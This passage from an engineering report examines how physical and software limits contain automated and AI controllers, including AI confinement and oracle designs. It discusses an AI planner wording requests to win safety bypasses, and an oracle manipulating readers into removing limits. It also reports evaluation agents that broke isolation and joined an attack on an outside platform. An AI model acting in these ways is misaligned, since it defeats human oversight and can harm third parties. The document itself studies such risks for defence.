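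The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, offers a rough guide to how people respond to such requests. After many kinds of malfunction, the machine paused and let the operator continue by pressing a single key, up to five times in a row. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified to becoming insensitive to malfunctions, after training that stressed how many safety mechanisms the machine had. At Hamilton, the display showed that the patient had received no dose, so the operator pressed the key four times. A technician from AECL, the manufacturer, later estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. Leveson and Turner report that Canada's regulator wanted the machine to require a full reset after a dose-rate malfunction, but AECL only reduced the limit from five presses to three.

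Those operators acted reasonably given their experience. Suppose 40 requests to continue arrive each day, and only one in 10,000 is dangerous. A supervisor who approves every request will go about 250 days on average before approving a dangerous one. Careful checking during that time only causes delay, so the supervisor learns to stop checking.

An AI planner could make this worse without intending to deceive. If its reward counts only production, and it learns from the results of its messages, it will tend to repeat whatever wording gets bypasses approved. It could also ask again after a refusal, perhaps when a different supervisor is on shift. A proof about the planner's commands to the vessel would not cover these messages unless the world model included the supervisor's response to them, which is much harder to model than a valve.

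Designers could send the planner's reports of faulty sensors to a maintenance team with no production target, which would check each report against an instrument the planner doesn't control. They could also wire the bypass key as in the mixer, so that turning it disconnects the planner. A planner rewarded for production would then usually lose reward by requesting a bypass, but it might still request one if a short interruption led to a permanently higher trip setting. Changes to the trip setting therefore need the same independent check as a bypass.

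## Can harm come through actions the limits allow?

An accident can happen even when a limit is in place and nobody bypasses it. The third condition for a physical limit was that the actions it permits are safe and that stopping is safe too. The designer has to judge both in advance, and several well-documented accidents began with a wrong judgement.

### A cap on each movement

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It did this when a sensor measured too high an angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air), a sign that the aircraft might be close to a stall.

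Boeing originally capped each of these movements at 0.6 degrees, and MCAS could act only if a second kind of sensor also detected unusual acceleration. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The company raised the cap to 2.5 degrees and removed the acceleration requirement.

The cap applied to one activation at a time. If the pilots moved the stabiliser back with their trim switches, MCAS stopped, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches if the sensor still gave a high reading. Suppose MCAS moves the stabiliser by *c* degrees each time, and the pilots undo *r* degrees before the next activation. Just after activation number *n*, the stabiliser has moved by

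*nc* − (*n* − 1)*r*

If *c* is 2.5 degrees and the pilots undo 80 per cent of each movement, then *r* is 2 degrees and six activations move the stabiliser by a net 5 degrees, slightly more than its whole nose-down travel from neutral. Under the original cap, with the same 80 per cent correction, it would take 38 activations to move that far. The smaller cap would have given the pilots much longer to work out what was wrong, but it would not have limited the total movement either.

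Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). Both times, a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor caused MCAS, an automated flight-control system, to push the nose down repeatedly, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. In the first crash, the crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control.

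Boeing had counted on pilots to deal with a faulty MCAS activation. CBS News reports that the company assumed they could respond in about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator. The stabiliser moved at about 0.27 degrees a second, so it would have moved about 1.1 degrees before a pilot reacted at four seconds. After 10 seconds, MCAS would have completed the full 2.5 degrees.

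The US Federal Aviation Administration approved a redesign of MCAS in 2020. The system now compares two sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. Pilots can always overcome its effect by pulling on the control column. This last change limits the system's overall effect, whereas the original cap limited only the size of each step.

An AI planner's permitted actions could add up to harm in the same way, even if no sensor were faulty. Suppose the water company's planner also adds chlorine to the tank, and the equipment allows at most 10 grams per command and one command a minute. The planner could then add 14.4 kg a day to water that needs less than 2 kg. The company could cap the total by feeding the doser from a small container that staff refill with 2 kg each morning. The planner could still use up that supply in 3 hours and 20 minutes, so the company would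 also need a lower cap on the rate.

Harm can also depend on when a permitted command arrives, because a command that is safe in one state of the plant can be destructive in another. In the 2007 Aurora test at Idaho National Laboratory, ordinary switching at the wrong moments damaged a large generator.

### An aircraft that did not register as landed

An interlock deals with this problem by checking the plant's state before it allows an action. The check can be wrong, as it was when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain on 14 September 1993.

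An airliner slows down on a runway mainly with spoilers, wing panels that rise to destroy lift; thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forward; and wheel brakes. Using spoilers or reversers at the wrong moment in flight can be disastrous. In 1991, a thrust reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. To guard against deployment in flight, the A320 kept its ground spoilers and reversers locked until its sensors showed that it had landed.

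Let *L* and *R* be 1 when the left and right main landing gear struts are compressed, which takes a load of about 6.3 tonnes on each. Let *W* be 1 when the main wheels on both sides are turning fast enough for a speed of 72 knots. The spoilers unlocked when

(*L* AND *R*) OR *W*

was 1, and the reversers unlocked when *L* AND *R* was 1. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, which was that the wheels had to spin up to 80 per cent of a computed reference speed.

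The crew expected wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and flew faster than usual. They also banked right to counter a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but the left wheels followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then *L* was 0. *W* was also 0, because the tyres were sliding on a film of water instead of turning. The locks worked as designed, and the pilots could not override them. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on, and two people died.

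Even if the aircraft had landed on both sides at once, the spoilers would still have stayed locked for about four seconds. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimates that at 149 knots the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight of about 59 tonnes. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, less than the 12.6 tonnes needed to compress both main struts. The lock kept the spoilers from deploying until there was enough weight on the wheels, but deploying them would have added that weight.

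The interlock was only one of several causes, and Leyman sees little point in singling one out. He calculated how far along the runway the aircraft would have stopped under different conditions. If one main wheel and the nose wheel had been enough to release the spoilers and brakes, it would have stopped at about 2,745 metres, just short of the end. If the tyres had not slid, it would have stopped at around 2,350 metres. If the crew had kept to the highest speed and tailwind in the airline's manual, it would have stopped at 2,225 metres.

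A lock that releases more easily has its own risks. Airbus has described a later A320 case in which the two engine computers registered the change between ground and flight at slightly different moments. This timing difference, combined with a bounce on landing, left one reverser deployed after the crew had decided to take off again.

### Valves that closed on loss of power

Engineers usually guard against an unreliable sensor or circuit by designing the system to fail into a safe state, but a state that is safe against one hazard may be dangerous when another arises. Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan had two isolation condensers to cool the reactor after a shutdown. Steam from the reactor flowed through pipes in a tank of water, condensed, and ran back to the reactor by gravity, so the system needed no pumps.

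These pipes carried reactor steam outside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. If one broke, radioactive steam could escape, so designers fitted an interlock that closed valves on the pipes when it detected a break. They also made the valves close if the interlock's control circuit lost power, since the circuit could then no longer detect a break.

When the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, the unit 1 reactor shut down automatically and its condensers started as designed. The operators switched them on and off to keep the reactor from cooling too fast. About 40 minutes later, the tsunami arrived and flooded the generators, batteries and power panels. According to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), the loss of power made the fail-safe logic shut down the condensers, and the reactor lost essentially all its cooling.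 The operators at first assumed that the condensers were working, because the instruments that would have shown the failure had also lost power.

A reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction stops. Unit 1 had a thermal power of 1,380 megawatts. An hour after shutdown, its fuel would still have been producing about 1 per cent of that, or 14 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour.

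Motors drove the valves, so a valve that began to close as the power failed could stop partway. TEPCO, the plant's owner, concluded that the valves inside the containment had not fully closed, but it could not tell how far open they were. Nuclear Engineering International reports that one condenser's tank was 65 per cent full in October, against a normal 80 per cent, and that an inspection found no leaks. Some water had therefore boiled away, but this doesn't show that the condenser did much cooling after the tsunami. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the valves were almost completely closed and that the condenser did not work from then on.

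Some power returned around 18:00, and indicator lamps showed that the valves outside the containment were shut. The operators opened two of them at 18:18 and saw and heard signs of steam, but the steam soon stopped, and at 18:25 they closed one valve again. TEPCO has since examined whether the condenser could have kept cooling the reactor if that valve had stayed open.

Designers choose a safe position for both control rods and valves like these to take when power fails. The safe position for the rods is fully inserted, whatever has gone wrong. The valves are safer closed if a pipe has broken but safer open if the reactor has no other cooling, so the designers had to choose one position. Closing the valves would have been reasonable if a single circuit had failed and other cooling systems still had power.

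### Relays that tripped one another

Most plants have several protective devices, and one device's safe response can endanger equipment that another protects. This happened across the electricity grid of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, and more than 50 million people lost power.

A generating plant usually has an overvoltage relay, which disconnects it from the grid if the voltage rises high enough to damage its equipment. Many Spanish wind and solar plants were lowering the voltage nearby that day by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment in alternating-current networks without doing useful work. When one of these plants disconnected to escape a high voltage, it stopped absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rose further for its neighbours.

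ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation from the association of European grid operators, identifies three major losses of generation.

| Time | Location | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Granada | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Badajoz | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres | 928 MW |

These trips removed 2,010 megawatts in about 20 seconds. At 12:33:19, the Iberian grid began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later the alternating-current lines to France disconnected.

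Earlier that day, before the first trip, operators had reconnected lines and reduced exports to calm oscillations in the grid. This worked but also raised the voltage. From 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. These plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that at a power factor of 0.98, a cut of that size removes about 100 megavolt-amperes of absorption. The Granada trip then removed another 165.

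At that moment, the main transmission line near Granada was at 417.9 kilovolts, within the normal European limit of 420. The relay measured the voltage on the plant's side of the equipment, where it was too high. Operators who watched only the transmission voltage would have had little warning.

A small example shows how the trips can spread. Suppose relays disconnect three plants when the voltage rises by a further 1, 2.5 and 4 kilovolts, and each trip raises the voltage at the remaining plants by 2 kilovolts. A disturbance of 1 kilovolt trips the first plant. This brings the total rise at the other two to 3 kilovolts, which trips the second. The rise at the third plant then reaches 5 kilovolts, and it trips too. If the first plant had stayed connected, the rise at the other two would have been only 1 kilovolt, and neither would have tripped.

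Albustami and Taha tested the effect in simulations of three standard test networks. With the relays in place, the event with the largest predicted cascade tripped 11, 4 and 17 plants. With the relays removed, only 3, 1 and 1 plants reached the voltage that would have tripped them. Operators may still need the relays, since the few plants that did reach that voltage might have been damaged. When the plants adjusted their reactive power in response to the voltage, only 2, 0 and 1 plants tripped with every relay still working.

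Some of the Spanish relays were flawed even individually. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that some plants had trip settings below the required limits and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. According to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*, investigators could not establish the cause of most of the later trips. They also put more weight on the grid's failure to control its voltage than on the relays. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes their finding that this failure was "the key phenomenon in the incident".

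Even correct settings would have left very little room between the highest voltage the grid was allowed to reach and the voltage at which plants were allowed to disconnect. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, and required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. The gap was therefore zero for some plants and 5 kilovolts for others. With the 420-kilovolt limit used elsewhere in Europe, it would have been 15 or 20.

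When a grid has too little generation, its frequency falls, and a second layer of protection automatically disconnects some customers to restore the balance. Power Magazine reports that this protection operated as designed but could not stop the collapse. The disconnections may have made the voltage worse, because customers' equipment can absorb reactive power too. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US electricity research institute EPRI, warns that disconnecting customers sometimes has this effect. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review, but its warning fits the official account, in which the loss of customers' reactive power absorption was one of the final steps in the collapse.

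### The small model inside each limit

All of these limits had a model of the world built into them, most of them unwritten. The A320's lock relied on the assumption that an aircraft on a runway either has weight on both main struts or has its wheels turning, which is true of nearly every landing. Like a verified planner's proof, a limit can therefore fail when the real plant behaves differently from the model.

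Physical limits still have a real advantage, because these models are much easier to check than an AI planner's world model. The A320's spoiler logic has three inputs and one output, so an engineer can examine all eight combinations in a few minutes. In each case, a fairly simple check could have exposed the mistake.

| Limit | Assumption that failed | Check that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
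| MCAS cap | Pilots would quickly correct a faulty activation | Simulator trials with a sensor stuck at a high reading |
| Switching controls in the Aurora test | A routine command would be harmless | A review of each command in every state of the plant |
| A320 ground lock | A landed aircraft has weight on both struts or turning wheels | A comparison of wing lift and strut load at high speed on a flooded runway |
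| Fukushima condenser valves | Closing is the safe response to lost control power | A walk through a total loss of power |
| Spanish overvoltage relays | Disconnecting one plant does not endanger the rest | A simulation of all the relays together |

A check helps only if somebody acts on the result. Boeing had much of the evidence it needed about MCAS. CBS News says that the slow response in the simulator appeared in six internal reports over several years, and that the test pilot described the situation as "catastrophic". In 2016, an engineer who had watched a pilot struggle in a simulator asked about repeated MCAS activations. Boeing did not tell the regulator about the slow response, and no rule required it to.

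The check also has to cover the right conditions. According to Leyman, the A320's logic would work at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed, and Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add up to 20 knots when they expected wind shear. A check at the manual's limit would have passed with 3 knots to spare. Leyman considers that margin too small for gusty weather. At Warsaw, the aircraft crossed the start of the runway about 29 knots too fast. Engineers would have found the problem only by checking speeds above the manual's limit.

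The National Research Council describes emergency procedures at Fukushima that did not cover a complete loss of power, instruments and controls. If the plant's planners had considered that event, an engineer could have traced the condenser's logic and seen that its valves would close just as the other cooling systems failed. The remedy might have been valves that staff could reach and open by hand, or a separate battery well above the flood level.

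The Iberian blackout is the hardest case for this reply, because small models that are each easy to check can be difficult to check together. Twenty relays form 190 pairs and can trip in more than a million combinations. Enlit World reports that the official investigation recommends checking that trip settings and time delays match the requirements. This should find relays set too low, but a relay can meet every requirement and still start a cascade.

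Albustami and Taha's method checks the relays together. It uses the current state of the grid to calculate how much a possible event would raise the voltage at each relay, then predicts which relays would trip next. In tests on 185 events in four simulated networks, it flagged all 55 events that set off further trips and only five that did not. None of the 122 events it certified as safe caused a further trip within the one-second test window. In a larger network modelled on the Iberian blackout, it flagged the drop in renewable output that began the collapse.

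These tests were simulations. In one network, disconnecting a customer's load tripped all four plants between 2.4 and 2.9 seconds later, although the method had certified that event as safe over two seconds. A planner that checked its actions only over that window could therefore choose one that led to a cascade just after it ended.

The method also needs detailed measurements. When the researchers gave it accurate voltage readings from each plant, with a small allowance for error, it could certify 110 of the 185 events. With measurements from the transmission side alone, 98 per cent of the plants had too little data for a conclusion, and the method could certify none of the events. A verifier for an AI planner that ran the grid would likewise need a world model that included the relays, and the voltage at each one, before it could prove that a command was safe.

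## Which AI systems already work behind such limits, and would the limits suit more general ones?

AI systems already run cooling plants, fusion experiments and a fighter aircraft. Each can send only a few kinds of command, and something outside the AI checks or caps those commands, usually software rather than hardware. A general AI system that writes text and uses the internet is harder to limit this way, because the effect of its output depends on who or what receives it.

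### Cooling data centres and other buildings

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended how to run the cooling in Google's data centres. Operators had to carry out the recommendations themselves, and told the developers that this took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version that acts on its own. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chooses the best combination that meets the operators' safety constraints. A control system in the data centre checks the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out. If the AI breaks a constraint, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also switch back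 to conventional rules at any time.

Apart from the operators, these limits are software. The cooling worked behind them, but Gamble and Gao do not report how often the automatic switch acted, so their results do not show how much the limits contributed. Efficiency was 12 per cent better than the historical level at launch and about 30 per cent better nine months later. Google deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings as a result.

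The size of the savings is uncertain. The 30 per cent figure compares the AI with earlier records, not with a conventional controller running over the same period, so other changes at the data centres may explain part of it. The 2016 system is credited with a better-known cut of up to 40 per cent in cooling energy. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics objected that this figure lacked peer review and reproducibility. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save.

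More recent figures do not isolate the AI's contribution. Google reports that in 2025 its data centres used an average of 0.09 units of energy on overheads such as cooling and power distribution for every unit used by the computers, but better buildings and equipment also lower that figure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the Google system as confirmed reinforcement learning, citing the lack of a public primary source.

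Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence from a later experiment in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They tested a similar system, BCOOLER, on the cooling plants of a university and a large commercial building. For three months at each site, BCOOLER and a conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand. BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the other site.

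Every five minutes, BCOOLER chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to run. It discarded any combination that broke one of 59 rules about the settings themselves, so it was guaranteed to follow those rules. Another 24 rules concerned later sensor readings, and BCOOLER could follow these only as well as it could predict the readings. The building's own control system then ran safety checks and could change a setting before passing it to the equipment.

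Each choice started with 100,000 candidate combinations, enough for a search to find errors in the prediction model. To guard against this, BCOOLER used several neural networks and treated disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Let μ be their average prediction for a reading, σ the spread of their predictions and *u* the limit. A combination was acceptable only if

μ + ασ ≤ *u*

where α sets how cautious the system is. Suppose the limit on a water temperature is 8°C, and the networks predict 7.6°C on average with a spread of 0.3°C. With α at 1, the left side is 7.9 and the combination is acceptable. With α at 2, it is 8.2 and BCOOLER discards the combination.

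This caution does not help when all the networks make the same mistake. The conventional controller had rarely varied many of its settings, so networks trained on its records often ignored those settings. Luo and colleagues found the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected.

BCOOLER broke some of the 24 rules, about as often as the conventional controller did. Some of those rules were too tight for either to follow, and at times the 59 rules left no permitted settings. The building managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable but had trouble writing down every rule in advance. Anyone who writes a safety specification for an AI planner is likely to have the same trouble.

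### Shaping a fusion plasma

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a hot plasma inside a ring-shaped vessel. The plasma can become unstable within milliseconds, so nobody could approve each command to the magnets. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a neural network in a simulator and then used it to control TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland. A conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the network at a preset moment. The network then set the voltages on all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. In one test, the plasma's boundary had a typical error of 0.75 centimetres, well within the researchers' 2-centimetre target.

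The network learned its operating limits during training. Whenever it exceeded one, such as the maximum coil current, the simulation stopped and the network received a penalty. The researchers used the same method to keep it away from conditions that the simulator represented badly, much as Dalrymple and colleagues propose keeping a planner where its world model is accurate. But training only makes a forbidden command less likely. A learned limit also leaves no record when it prevents such a command, so nobody can count how often that happens.

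Other designs put a separate limit between the network and the coils. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) describes a controller for a Chinese tokamak in which software clipped changes in the voltage commands to 20 volts per millisecond. Like Boeing's original cap on MCAS, this restricts each step but not the total. The power supplies also allowed each coil's current to cross zero only once, and the researchers relied on a penalty during training to keep the controller within that limit.

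In *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026) limit their network to proposing target currents for the coils. Conventional controllers choose the voltages, keep the plasma stable and enforce the operating limits. They mention concerns that networks that control the voltages directly may not be compatible with protecting the machine. In experiments on the TCV tokamak, their design shaped the plasma more accurately than the standard way of preparing a run. The conventional layer is still software, but engineers can analyse it without understanding the network.

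### A fighter aircraft and a particle accelerator

The US Air Force's X-62A is a modified F-16 that experimental software can fly. DARPA, a US military research agency, announced in April 2024 that AI programs had flown it on 21 test flights, including mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, and DARPA said they never needed to during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but 21 flights is a small sample. Even if all of them had gone without an intervention, the chance of needing one on a given flight could be as high as 13 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

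Language models have also begun to operate scientific machines. The Advanced Light Source in California is a particle accelerator that produces bright X-rays for experiments. *Agentic AI for Multi-Stage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility Particle Accelerator* (Hellert and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system there that takes a request in ordinary English, writes a plan for staff to inspect, finds the right control channels, and then writes and runs a script on the accelerator. The system can use only a limited set of tools. In one experiment, it cut preparation time by a factor of about 100 while keeping to the safety constraints that apply to human operators. Those constraints on the AI are also software, although accelerators normally have separate interlocks to protect people from the beam.

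| AI system | What it could command | Main limits described | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data-centre cooling | Cooling equipment, every 5 minutes | Two sets of software checks; operators can take over | About 30% better efficiency than before |
| BCOOLER | 12 cooling settings, every 5 minutes | Software checks in the AI and the building's controls | 9% and 13% less energy |
| TCV, 2022 | Voltages on 19 coils, 10,000 times a second | Limits learned in training | Plasma boundary accurate to about 0.75 cm |
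| TCV, 2026 | Target currents for the coils | Conventional controllers | More accurate shape than the standard method |
| X-62A | The aircraft's manoeuvres | Safety pilots with an off switch | No switch-off needed in the dogfights |
| Advanced Light Source | Accelerator settings, through scripts | A limited set of tools and a plan staff can inspect | About 100 times less preparation time |

None of these projects tested what a hardware limit would add, because none compared the same AI with and without one. The Therac machines remain better evidence of that, though they used no AI.

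### What regulators advise

In their December 2025 principles, CISA and eight partner agencies advise operators to be cautious about arrangements like these. They recommend limiting AI's active control of industrial equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can escalate before an operator notices it. Besides the outward transfer of data described earlier, they endorse using a broker, an intermediary that supplies what the AI needs without giving it a standing connection. They also recommend one-way transfer for data that continues to a business network.

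Operators should also plan how to bypass or replace the AI if it fails, and set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation. A bypass is useful only if staff can still run the plant without the AI, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI erodes those skills. Regular practice without the AI would help preserve them. The agencies also note that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. A device that needs one would not work behind a diode, so operators should ask before buying whether the AI can run on site.

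The principles state that people remain responsible for safety, whatever tools they use. They are voluntary, however, and do not override existing law.

Three nuclear regulators, Canada's CNSC, the UK's ONR and the US NRC, gave related advice in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which is neither a requirement nor formal guidance. The paper classifies uses of AI by how much a failure would matter and how much autonomy the AI has. A mistake by an AI that helps design a safety system could be serious, but engineers have time to check its work. They may not have time to check an AI that adjusts a reactor's controls.

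For many uses, the regulators suggest pairing the AI with the simplest possible technology, which can prevent the AI's unknown failures from causing harm. A float switch beside an AI planner would be one example. The regulators also say that some failures would be so serious that an operator would find it very hard to justify using AI at all.

In one of their examples, an AI that cannot operate anything studies maintenance records for a nuclear station's turbines and identifies work that staff could skip. With less maintenance, the turbines may trip more often, which can shut down the reactor and place extra demands on its protection system. The single-channel interlock described earlier allowed more accidents as demands became more frequent. A reactor's protection system is much more reliable, but extra demands reduce its margin too. A data diode would not prevent this, because the AI's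 advice reaches the turbines through the maintenance schedule.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is due to apply from January 2027. It requires manufacturers to ensure that a machine whose control system learns or changes its own behaviour stays within its defined task and space of movement. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times. A manufacturer could meet the first requirement with mechanical stops, software or both. The limit on the task is harder to enforce mechanically than the limit on movement, because a steel block can stop an arm from reaching a worker but cannot detect whether the arm is packing the right box.

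### Robots that plan in words

The same difficulty affects robots run by foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and used for many tasks. A worker might tell such a robot to fetch a pallet, and the model would turn the instruction and camera images into actions. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) reviews ways to decide whether a robot should carry out a proposed action, and finds that no single line of research covers the whole problem.

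He calls one part of the problem an interface mismatch. Safety filters work on commands such as a speed or a torque, and need a known set of safe states. A foundation model may instead produce a written plan, code or a list of waypoints (positions for the robot to pass through). Suppose a model gives a robot arm two waypoints on opposite sides of a worker. Both positions are safe, but the straight line between them goes through the worker. The waypoints also don't specify how fast the arm should move or how hard it may push.

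Another program has to turn the waypoints into a path and then into motor commands, and a conventional limit can act only after that. A cap on motor torque would still apply, but it would be the same whether the arm was carrying a cushion or a pan of boiling oil. A check that distinguished between them would need a camera, a program to recognise the pan and a world model that includes how boiling oil can injure people. Its trusted base would be much larger than the torque cap's.

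Or gives an example in which the command is easy to check but the information about the surroundings is wrong. A warehouse robot travelling at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres to stop, including its response time and a safety margin. If something blocks its view beyond 0.8 metres, the robot should slow down, however high the model's confidence that the aisle is clear. But if an out-of-date map shows an empty aisle, the stopping calculation uses a false distance and approves the command. A bumper switch would detect the obstacle only after the robot had hit it.

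Checks on plans can still help a lot. Attackers have reportedly tricked robots controlled by language models into harmful actions. RoboGuard, a program that applies safety rules suited to the robot's surroundings, is reported to have cut the share of unsafe plans carried out from 92 per cent to below 2.5 per cent. But an attacker could keep trying until a harmful action got through, as with the imperfect safety check described earlier. A cap on the arm's energy would not weaken under repeated attempts, though it would do nothing about harm that needs little energy, such as turning on a gas tap.

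Speed is another reason to keep a separate layer close to the motors. Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, report that some controllers based on image-generation methods produce only one or two decisions a second on a robot's own computer. A robot moving at 1 metre per second therefore travels between half a metre and a metre before the next decision. One technique raises the rate from about 1.5 to more than 60 decisions a second, which cuts the distance to under 2 centimetres. Many designers also use a large model to interpret the task slowly while a small one controls the movement.

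The link between the two models is a natural place for a narrow interface. Designers could let the large model choose only from tested skills, such as "move to shelf 4" or "lower the fork", each with its own limits on speed and force. The robot would be easier to check but less adaptable, since it couldn't use a new movement until somebody had tested it.

### How much a command can carry

Interfaces can be compared by the number of bits they carry. If an AI planner may choose one of four temperature set-points every 15 minutes, each choice carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the planner can send at most 8 bits an hour. BCOOLER's interface was wider. If each of its 12 settings had 100 possible values, each action would carry about 80 bits, for a total of a little under 1,000 bits an hour. If the network at TCV chose each voltage from 1,024 levels, it would send 1.9 million bits a second.

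A low rate limits how much information the planner can pass to somebody else. At 8 bits an hour, sending 168 eight-bit characters would take a week, and copying a large AI model out through the set-points would take millions of years. That rate is an upper limit, and noise or a shorter list of permitted settings would reduce it.

But as with side channels, the bit rate is a poor measure of potential harm to the plant. A single bit could open a dam's gates if it were connected to them. The network at TCV sends far more data than either cooling system, but it can directly set only coil voltages. To judge an interface, an engineer has to look at what the receiver does with each message.

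General AI systems are harder to limit in this way. The information theorist Claude Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries about one bit per letter, so an answer of 3,000 letters carries about 3,000 bits, less than a six-hundredth of what the TCV network would send in a second. But the answer could be a recipe, a legal threat or a computer program, and its effect depends on who reads it or which machine runs it. No engineer can list the effects of every possible answer, as they can for four set-points.

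### The reader as an actuator

An oracle is an AI system that can act on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, examined several ways of controlling one and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. The main difficulty is that a reader who follows the AI's advice turns its words into physical effects, and so is an actuator in this report's terms. Unlike a motor, a reader has no rated maximum output, and the AI can persuade the reader to remove other limits.

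Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, propose two designs that would give the AI no reason to manipulate its readers. The first, a low-bandwidth oracle, picks its answer from a short list that people wrote in advance. A laboratory could ask which of 1,024 harmless compounds to test first, and the answer would carry only 10 bits. The oracle could not add an argument or a plan, and if every item on the list is safe, no single choice can do much harm. As with any permitted action, a long series of answers needs a separate check. People also have to think of the right compound and put it on the list before the oracle can choose it.

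In the second design, the counterfactual oracle, a random event sometimes hides the answer so that nobody reads it. An automatic system then compares the hidden answer with what actually happens and gives the AI a reward for accuracy. If people do read the answer, the AI gets a fixed reward *c* whatever it wrote. Let *p* be the probability that the answer stays hidden, and *R*(*a*) the reward for a hidden answer *a*. The expected reward is

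*pR*(*a*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

Only the first term depends on the answer, so the AI gains nothing by influencing a reader. It does best by predicting what will happen if nobody sees the prediction.

This could work for tomorrow's rainfall, which an instrument can measure without anyone reading the forecast. It suits a bridge design less well, because somebody has to read the design and build the bridge to find out how good it is. A forecast may also be wrong when people act on it. If the oracle predicts an epidemic and the health service responds with a vaccination campaign, the epidemic may never happen.

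Both designs depend on physical limits as well as incentives. Hidden answers must stay hidden, and the oracle must have no other way to communicate. The counterfactual design also assumes that the AI seeks only the reward for its current answer. If training gave the AI some other goal, it might write persuasive answers anyway. A list of 1,024 choices would still restrict that AI, so the low-bandwidth design assumes less about the AI's goals.

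### A computer designed to confine an AI

*GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) applies hardware enforcement to a general AI system. The AI model runs on its own processor cores, and a separate set of cores runs the hypervisor, the software that supervises it. No wires connect the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory, the network or any storage device. To use a device, the model has to write a request in a shared area of memory, which the hypervisor can carry out or refuse. On an ordinary computer, a hypervisor and the software it supervises can share cores and memory, which lets information leak between them through side channels.

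The design has six levels of confinement. In normal operation, the least strict, the model can communicate through the hypervisor. Stricter levels cut off all its communication, physically disconnect the cables and finally destroy the equipment. Seven people share control. Any three can agree to tighten the confinement, but loosening it takes five, so a model that persuaded four of them would still not have enough votes to get out. The hypervisor and the control console also exchange regular signals, and if the signals stop, the system disconnects itself, just as a contactor opens when its coil loses power.

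Guillotine is a proposal with no prototype or test results. It would make effect exclusivity easier to establish for electronic connections, but it depends on an unspecified program to detect misbehavior by the model. It also controls the route an answer takes more firmly than the answer's influence on people, so at the normal level, a harmful suggestion that looks reasonable could reach a reader through the approved route.

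### When isolation failed in practice

Confining general AI agents has already proved difficult. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation communicated with one another although they were supposed to be isolated, and many joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, described the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026).

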